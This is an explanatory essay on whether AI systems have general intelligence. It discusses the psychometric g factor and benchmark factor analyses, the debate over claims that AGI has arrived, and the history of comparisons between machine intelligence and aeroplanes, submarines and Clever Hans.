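In Spearman's model, a test score has two parts, one from g and one specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9, an arithmetic test 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.7. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56.

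Psychologists observe only the correlations and have to work backwards to the loadings. With three tests this proves little, because some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. The model can fail once there are four tests. A memory test with a loading of 0.6, for example, should correlate with the other three at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same answer each time. Here 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all come to about 0.302. Real scores fit this only roughly, because tests of similar kinds correlate more than g alone would predict. Most psychologists therefore now put several broad abilities, such as learned knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, between g and the individual tests.

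*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the case for g. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and it predicts job performance, education and health. Estimates of g from two sets of tests, designed by different people to measure different things, correlate at more than 0.95.

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that none of this requires a single ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, which all vary equally from person to person, and each test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. Vocabulary uses 81 of them, arithmetic 64 and puzzles 49, all picked at random. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 52, and people who are strong in those 52 will tend to do well on both tests. The correlation between the two tests is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 52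 divided by 72, which is about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 and 0.56 for the other pairs, so the hundred abilities produce the same correlations as Spearman's single ability.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities could start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary reads more, which improves her vocabulary and her general knowledge. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical summary that both Thomson and van der Maas can accept, from psychological g, a real capacity in the mind that causes the scores. The correlations are very good evidence for the summary, but they cannot show that the capacity exists, because Thomson's and van der Maas's explanations predict them too.

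Gopnik's view that intelligence consists of several conflicting abilities is compatible with the correlations, because abilities can compete within a person and still correlate across people. Similarly, rich families tend to have both larger houses and more expensive holidays than poor ones, although no family can spend the same money on both. Gopnik's main example is the conflict between exploring, which means trying unlikely possibilities to find out how the world works, and exploiting, which means using what one already knows to get something done. She argues that a long childhood lets people do much of the exploring first.

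The statistic g describes how people differ, not how many things they can do, though it's easy to confuse it with generality. If everyone could do every mental task equally well, their scores would not vary and g would disappear, even though everyone's intelligence would be as general as possible.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard test for AI) as one of the mental tests. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and twelve benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled learned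 knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new. A 2023 study of 29 models had instead found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that are not varied enough.

Newer analyses mostly find one large factor behind models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. The research group Epoch AI combines thirty-nine benchmarks in its capabilities index, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and Epoch AI estimated many missing scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation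 of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between benchmarks in the same one.

Progress over time explains part of this. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost anything, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations whatever the cause. To test how much this matters, Krakauer took nineteen models with complete scores on five benchmarks, used each model's release date to predict its scores, and analysed only what was left over. The main factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explained only part of the correlation, at least in this small sample.

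Money might explain much of the rest. Expensive phones have better cameras, longer battery life and brighter screens than cheap ones, so these features correlate, but that isn't evidence of a general phone ability. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to raise all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

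Epoch AI's second component is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and skill at mathematics did not automatically follow. But the component was only borderline significant. On the other side, Epoch AI mentions that early language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks despite being trained only to predict text, so some of their breadth came without task-specific training.

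Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. When he analyzed separate periods, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months and 64% after that. The last figure comes from four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the largest direction would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, on the same four benchmarks, the share never fell below 90%.

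Adding people to the comparison complicates it much more than adding new models does. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) starts from the fact that most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot place people above models on one test and below them on the other, so the paper uses four scales, for fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar puzzles), scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, and roughly level with skilled non-specialists on agent work. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

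Those positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and four of the ten runs placed the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. We can be much more confident that a single scale fails, because that follows directly from the reversed rankings. Models may differ from one another mainly along one dimension while differing from people along several. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a similar view and concludes that failing at something obvious doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence, since even very capable systems will sometimes do so, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't prove a system can do much else.

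### Are people general?

AGI is usually defined by comparison with people, which assumes that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues reject that assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and planning, and that people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it. On their view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary software beats him easily.

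Carlsen shows that people have limits, but his chess is also evidence that people can learn skills evolution never selected them for. Calculus and reading are other examples. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, but they object to calling that range general.

Their theoretical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search methods, which look for the best among many options. They proved that any two methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average, if every possible way of assigning values to the options counts equally. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. In a small example, three lights come on in turn, each red or green, and a learner must predict the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences. After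 two reds, a sensible learner predicts red and a perverse one predicts green, and each is right for one of the two sequences that start that way. The same is true of the other three openings, so each learner is right four times out of eight.

The result depends on counting all the sequences equally. Nearly all the possible ways of assigning values have no pattern, but the world has many. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and nearby places have similar soil. When some sequences are likelier than others, one learner can do better than another, and Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one way of making the sequences unequal. The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable task, but not one that beats all others on every task people care about.

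Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will outperform it. This would follow if learning one task never helped with another, but arithmetic helps with physics, accounting and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure and harm when they conflict, so the value of specialisation has to be determined case by case. Their best example is AlphaFold, a program designed only to predict protein structures, which greatly improved on earlier methods.

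Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on social media in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment, which nobody claims people have. He argued that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and that under those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

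Neither standard is much use for telling general systems from narrow ones. A cheap laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote on Daily Nous that a universal computer can imitate any other machine, but usually far more slowly, and that the slowness might make it much less intelligent than the machine it imitates. If the standard is all possible problems, a person and a chess program both handle a share close to zero. Majumdar points out that if "any problem" really means any, no machine can qualify, because some problems have no computable solution, and that if it means any problem in some set, whether a machine qualifies depends on which set is chosen.

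Both sides would probably agree that people are general across the tasks that come up in human life and that a chess program is not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means, and the rest is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, and they expect it to consist of specialists, with one AI predicting how proteins fold and another doing laundry.

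This goal has much in common with the one it would replace. A system that could learn to outdo people at anything they do would satisfy Hassabis, whatever it was called. Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's economic definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But someone also has to choose the tasks for measuring how fast a system learns, and they don't specify which tasks count as useful. Their goal does differ in its emphasis on learning speed, which, as they say, brings them close to Chollet.

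### Ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made the opposite choice in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), taking the human mind as their standard. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrowed the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists had built from people's test scores, and chose ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

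The breakdown is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, where GPT-4 had got less than half, but both models got nothing for storing long-term memories, because they did not keep what they learned from one conversation to the next. A system with the same defect but full marks in everything else would score 90%, yet a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold most jobs. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, like Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine, though Hendrycks and colleagues make theirs openly.

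It isn't clear that ten abilities identified in people are the right ones for machines. Psychologists found them by looking at which scores rise and fall together across people. Once Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores of the models he studied, difficult mathematics scores rose and fell with difficult science scores, and school arithmetic scores with coding scores. School arithmetic and difficult science scores tended to move in opposite directions. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat both kinds of mathematics as one ability.

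### The argument that AGI has arrived

Four San Diego scholars, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), announced in *Nature* that AGI has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, rather than adding up scores. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It also doesn't require superintelligence or a human brain, which nobody would demand of an intelligent alien.

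The main step concerns evidence. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues say that the same should apply to machines. Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.
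- The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models met the first two tiers. They concluded that the models have general intelligence, since people routinely attribute it to one another on much weaker evidence.

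They answer many objections by finding a person or an imaginary being with the same limitation. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require movement. The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, so intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one, so learning slowly from huge amounts of data doesn't rule out intelligence. Chollet would reject the last argument, since he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

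The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI shifts during their argument. They define AGI by what humans can do, but respond to critics who mention tasks that involve controlling a body by calling that requirement anthropocentric. They could fix this by stating which tasks count as cognitive. Their argument would then depend on that list, which people who think skilled movement takes a great deal of intelligence would not accept.

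### The replies

The first response to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, was that AI had been at that level for more than two years, and the next was "No, of course not." In the best of the more considered replies, readers dispute the inference from behaviour to intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, returned to the gigantic look-up table, which could in principle answer anything a judge typed and still not be intelligent. He thinks behaviour still matters, because people infer intelligence as the best explanation of what someone does, but the best explanation depends on what else they know. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock convincing wax ones. Similarly, an exam answer is evidence of intelligence when it comes from a student without a phone, but may not be when it comes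 from a machine that draws on an enormous amount of text.

This is a good reason to distrust exam scores. It's a weaker argument against a machine that solves a problem whose answer nobody had written down, because a table can only return what somebody put in it. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent.

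Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, proposes a stricter standard, under which someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does to establish that it is AGI. Vannacci argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any mention of intelligence, whereas nobody has a comparable explanation for people. But any working machine's mechanism accounts for what it does, and people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learned. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

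Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and they offer an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when given explicitly uncertain material. This difference is relevant to hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. Chen and colleagues respond to that problem by pointing out that people have false memories too, but a commenter on Daily Nous objected that a professor can usually say roughly where her own knowledge runs out.

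Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in calling the models' abilities mere "statistical approximation". Researchers can measure how well a system judges its own uncertainty, and developers can improve it, as with any other capability. The paper's list of other shortcomings is also out of date. It includes difficulty with long chains of reasoning, but by late August the best models were about level with skilled people on long tasks as agents, according to the four-axis analysis.

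*Turing cycles*, a blog reply, objects more to the question than to the argument. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That fits benchmark results, in which the same model outscores committees of experts on one scale and trails individual experts on another. People are uneven too, as Chen and colleagues could reply, but a person who knows more science than a committee of specialists rarely loses to ordinary adults at simple visual puzzles.

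### Major discoveries

In February the superhuman tier looked distant. AI systems had already produced correct proofs for some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these proofs. Citing Terence Tao and other mathematicians, they argued that the systems had rapidly searched and recombined existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

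The results since May are harder to discount. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture that month, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI. A team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, also proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, and Google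 DeepMind posted the proof on 2 December.

The obscurity of the problems cannot explain these proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and many of the best mathematicians of the past century and a half had worked on it. Some of the proofs may still turn out to recombine known techniques, but so do many proofs by people, including celebrated ones. A human mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have met the superhuman tier on any reasonable reading, so it would be inconsistent to deny that AI has now met it in mathematics, though some credit belongs to the people who chose the problems and guided the work.

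The results also count against the strong form of the case for specialists. Fable and Gemini 4, which DeepMind's agents used, are general-purpose models that also write emails and computer programs. They were not built for number theory or algebra the way AlphaFold was built for proteins.

However, mathematics suits machines unusually well because proofs can be checked without experiments, so a system can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. A biologist with a new theory of ageing may have to wait years for evidence. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that experts would find it hard to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI, and outside mathematics that still seems likely. Chen and colleagues did not need the top tier for their conclusion. Their critics had mostly objected to the models'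 reliability and range, and a proof in number theory does little to settle those objections.

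## What does the comparison with aeroplanes, cars and submarines show?

Several critics of the San Diego scholars refused to accept language models' good answers as signs of intelligence because of how the models produce them. A common reply is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. People have made such comparisons for more than sixty years and have drawn different conclusions from them.

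### From Armer to the pigeons

In an essay called "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared intelligence with the ability to transport things. A bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates the RAND paper to September 1960 and the version in the magazine *Datamation* to March 1963. Armer argued that both abilities have many aspects. A car carries a family along a motorway faster than anyone can run, but it can't climb a ladder. A ship carries far more than a car, but only on water, so nobody looks for one correct ranking of cars, ships and legs. Armer thought researchers should find out how capable machines could become in each aspect of intelligence, instead of arguing about whether they could be intelligent at all.

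The mathematician H. H. Campaigne used flight in a similar way, starting from Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of mechanical wings. Campaigne expected the question of whether machines think to "go away" as people learned more about machines and rational human behaviour, but people still ask it.

The submarine comparison comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom people often misquote. Thakkar, in *Can Submarines Swim?*, quotes him as saying that whether a computer can think is "no more interesting" than whether a submarine can swim. Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, actually told a conference in Austin that whether machines can think is "about as relevant" as whether submarines can swim. The wording matters less than the context, which was a complaint that the founders of computing had left everyone confused about what the subject was, Turing with his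 criteria for thinking machines and John von Neumann with his wild analogies between computers and brains. Later in the talk Dijkstra attacked the "fundamental dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. People now quote the remark in defence of AI, but he was not enthusiastic about AI. He thought the question irrelevant to the real work of keeping programs simple enough to understand.

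In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Many commentators said the computer showed no intelligence because it only searched blindly through millions of possible moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Judging by the line that heads Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think*, the *New York Times* version left out the words "about chess", which makes the claim much broader.

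McDermott thought Deep Blue was at most a little bit intelligent, because he took breadth to be the essence of intelligence and Deep Blue couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He objected only to the argument that it wasn't intelligent because it worked blindly. Each neuron in a brain does tiny things that show no intelligence, so any real explanation of intelligence will have to be made of unintelligent steps. Suppose a grandmaster plays well by unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. People call this insight because the right move just occurs to her, but they would call the same comparisons blind in a computer, where anyone could read through them one by one.

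A year earlier the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same image to argue the opposite. In an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, he said he used to think chess required thought, but that a player can bypass deep thinking just as a flier can do without flapping. McDermott likens thinking to flying, which the machine does in its own way, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping, which the machine avoids. They agree about aeroplanes and about how Deep Blue worked. Anyone who uses the comparison has to decide beforehand whether thinking is more like flying or flapping, and the comparison gives no basis for choosing.

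Hayes and Ford make the comparison in most detail in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), in a section headed "On Computational Wings". They wanted AI researchers to give up Turing's game as a goal because it rewards imitation. A flying machine built to the same standard would have to be indistinguishable from a bird. Early inventors had good reason to copy birds, since nobody knew which features mattered, and around 1900 somebody patented a flying suit with feathered wings. According to Hayes and Ford, progress came when inventors set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio as separate problems and solved them one at a time. Biology later benefited from what engineers learned. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and only then could anyone recognise one in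 a gull's wing.

In *What Is AI?*, a section of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig make the same point with a joke. They write that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build "machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons".

They also say that artificial flight succeeded when inventors "stopped imitating birds", which is too simple. The Wrights steered their first aeroplane by twisting its wingtips, and Weiss reports that some historians consider this bird-inspired mechanism the pivotal innovation. Designers soon abandoned it because faster and heavier aircraft needed stiff wings. Neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, are a similar case in AI. In 1997 McDermott listed them among several techniques that worked some of the time, and every leading language model now uses one. Imitation can be a good way to start if engineers are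 free to drop whatever doesn't help.

"Artificial Flight and Other Myths", a satire from the webcomic Dresden Codak that Boing Boing excerpted, is narrated by a learned bird who defines true flight as powered, feathered locomotion by flapping wings. This definition excludes bats and insects. An artificial flier would have to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it was a bird. The satire works well against sceptics who build human biology into their definition of intelligence, but it relies on every reader already knowing that aeroplanes fly, and no such agreement exists about whether machines think.

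### The argument in steps

Without the birds, the argument is short:

1. Different mechanisms can perform the same function.
2. Whether something has an ability depends on whether it performs the function, whatever the mechanism.
3. So the fact that a machine works unlike a human mind is no objection to calling it intelligent.

Aeroplanes are enough to prove the first premise, and the conclusion follows if the second is true. The argument is useful because some people, such as the commentators on Deep Blue, see that a machine works differently from a person and conclude from this alone that it isn't intelligent. But the argument doesn't show that any particular machine performs the function. Plenty of early aeroplanes had fixed wings and never left the ground. Giving an example of something a thinking person can do and a language model can't is therefore a different objection.

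The second premise is much harder to defend, because people don't apply words to artefacts by a single rule. Russell and Norvig point out in *Philosophical Foundations* that English speakers say aeroplanes fly but don't say submarines swim, while Russian speakers apply their word for swimming to ships as well. Naval engineers face the same problems in either language. Chemists agreed that artificial urea was urea because it had the right properties, but a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would still not be Château Latour, because the wine has to come from a particular place. Russell and Norvig conclude that convention determines whether a word applies because of a thing's behaviour or because of its origin, and that no convention exists yet for artificial minds.

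The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that intelligence is like urea, which is real even when it is made artificially. On this view, a tsunami can be fake, if it is a mirage or computer graphics, but intelligence can't, because acting intelligently is being intelligent. This restates the second premise more strongly but gives no reason to believe it. Rapaport (2022) offers some reasons in *Will AI Succeed?*. One is that a computer that composes in the style of Bach is really writing music, however bad the music is. He also quotes a thought experiment about visitors from space who impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to have only a mixture of gases inside them. It would be odd to conclude from this discovery that they had never been thinking.

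The visitors are convincing partly because they didn't learn their poetry from ours. If they had first read everything people ever wrote, some of their poems would be weaker evidence that they think, for the same reason that Maudlin was suspicious of apples in a shop known for its wax ones. The thought experiment shows that thinking doesn't require brain cells, but not how much intelligent behaviour is enough evidence of thinking in something that learned from human examples.

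### Checking flight and checking thought

Someone who knows nothing about birds can check whether an aeroplane flies by seeing whether it stays up, and she can measure how far it goes and how much it carries. People might argue about whether a balloon flies or only floats, but passengers can travel in one without settling the question.

The nearest equivalent for thought is a problem whose solution people can check without knowing how anyone found it, such as proving a theorem or writing a program. AI has done extremely well by this standard, up to and including the Riemann hypothesis. Much of what people use thinking for can't be checked this way. A friend's advice about leaving a job may be good even if the new job goes badly, and only other readers can assess an editor's opinion of a novel. Assessing such answers itself takes thought, and the assessor may give too much credit for fluent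 writing.

Even when an AI system's answers can be checked, one correct answer proves less about its ability than one Atlantic crossing proves about an aeroplane's range. The system may have memorised the answer, so an examiner has to know something about what it has already seen.

Armer's comparison with transport therefore fits better than the one with flight. It leads to many separate checks and leaves room for the things machines don't replace. Cars, for example, can't climb stairs. Hayes and Ford note that aeroplanes reach three times the speed of sound, but doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. Hadhazy wrote in *In the Future, Airplane Wings Will Flap* (2013) that aircraft were still far less manoeuvrable than an ordinary pigeon. Fixed wings aren't better at every size. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of Flapping-Wing Micro Air Vehicles*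 (2019) explains that flapping is highly efficient at the small scales found in nature but loses this advantage at the size of a crewed aircraft.

Cars changed cities and replaced most working horses even though they can't climb stairs, so a list of things that AI can't do is poor evidence that it will change little. But more than a century of making aeroplanes faster has not produced an airliner that can perch, so great progress in some of AI's abilities doesn't guarantee that the others will follow.

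### Why the mechanism still matters

Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist interviewed by *Undark*, uses the example of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. Without realising it, people tensed as they watched the taps and relaxed slightly at the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

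Judged by correct answers alone, Hans could count. But his actual method made him fail whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Someone who accepts the second premise can fairly reply that Hans failed a better test of the same function, and that Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions, not by examining the horse's internal workings. But there are endless conditions one could change, and Pfungst needed a suspicion about the mechanism to know which ones to try.

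Emily Bender's argument about language also concerns what a method leaves out. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller distinguished form (the sounds or marks of a language) from meaning (the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends). They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can cut in and impersonate one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do with only some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and cannot work out a useful answer from the patterns. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

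This is a better objection than the one about flapping because it names a function that the system is supposed to lack, which is connecting words to things. But its prediction has turned out to be poor. Present-day language models can give usable advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them, and text evidently carries more information about the world than the story suggests. Many models also learn from pictures and from the results of running programs, so the premise that they learn from text alone doesn't apply to them. Bender could answer that good advice about bears is still only form, but then no behaviour could be evidence against her view, and the disagreement would be about the word "meaning". Her argument is still a good reason not to take fluent writing as proof that a system has kept track of the facts.

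In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program understands nothing, even if its answers are perfect. He compared it to a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that people outside think he speaks it. Many critics answered that the whole system of man, book and room would understand Chinese. Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition is addition, and that whether mental processes are more like storms or addition depends on one's theory of the mind.

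Thakkar uses Searle's Chinese room to argue that a computer gets answers without understanding, just as a submarine gets the result of swimming without the act. Even if Thakkar is right, we can't infer from this what the answers will be, because the man in Searle's room never makes a mistake that a Chinese speaker wouldn't. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program can learn from Clever Hans but not from the Chinese room, because Searle's argument is about whether a machine has a mind, and most hospitals aren't asking that.

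### Different mistakes

If mechanisms matter because they affect where an ability fails, people and machines with similar average scores should make different mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published on 24 November, is a test of this kind. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

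The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to about 86%. Part of that fall is expected, because a model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors at random would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Careful people make mistakes as well. The kind of error is more revealing than the rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual tasks than on text. The models make these errors even though they can prove theorems about class groups. We wouldn't expect that combination in a person, who usually has trouble reading a sign because of poor eyesight.

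Kelly and colleagues chose each family's starting question partly because a leading model's failure on it would be surprising, so the exam doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. A test designed around human weaknesses would make people look just as strange. *FlowBench* (2026), which asks about positions and distances in a scene after a movement, gives some idea of the result. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. When the movement changed which things were in front of which, people scored only 54%, and all their errors were answers that had been correct before the movement. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Together, the two tests show that a machine's success at one visual task predicts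 its success at another less well than it would in a person, but they don't show that machines are bad at seeing.

People are used to judging one another from small samples. If an accountant explains a tax rule well, they assume she can also copy a number from a photograph of a receipt. That assumption comes from long experience with human minds, and it may be wrong for a language model. So even if the aeroplane argument is right that a machine can be intelligent without being like a person, the difference is still an excellent reason for anyone who relies on the machine to test it on things nobody would bother to test in a person.

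### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that AI gets results, but he describes it as agency without intelligence. An agent in his sense needs only to interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside prompt, and be able to adapt how it behaves. It doesn't need understanding, intentions or a mental life. On his account, engineers have succeeded by separating the ability to complete a task from the intelligence that people would need to complete it.

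He explains that this works because people rearrange the world to suit the machine. A dishwasher cleans plates in a closed box with racks and jets of hot water, and it doesn't need to recognise which plates are dirty because its owner does that when she loads it. Similarly, cars are so useful mainly because people have covered the land with roads.

The view that machines succeed without thinking is easy to confuse with the different view that they think in another way. McDermott holds that an aeroplane really flies and that Deep Blue really thinks about chess, though by unfamiliar means. Floridi agrees with Hofstadter that the machine has found a way to succeed without thinking. The two sides could agree on every test score, but they use "intelligence" differently. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only results, so a sufficiently versatile agent without intelligence would be a contradiction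 under it.

Floridi's explanation suggests a prediction that can be tested, that machines should perform worse where nobody has prepared the surroundings for them. General-purpose agents are a possible counterexample, because they work with documents, websites and programs that people made for one another. Floridi could reply that anything on a computer is already in a form that suits machines. Having a robot cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen would be a fairer test. If it could do so reliably in any kitchen, prepared surroundings would explain little of its success.

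### How aircraft became dependable

The comparison usually stops with the first flight, but most of the work that made aircraft useful came afterwards, and some came before. The Wrights found that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's lift tables weren't quite accurate, so they measured small model wings in their own wind tunnel. By 1902 they had a better wing profile and a movable rudder that kept the aircraft from swinging the wrong way in a turn. With enough power, "even a barn door will fly", as AOPA's *The aileron's the thing* puts it. The Wrights thought control was the important part, so they applied for a patent on the 1902 glider, not on the powered aeroplane of 1903.

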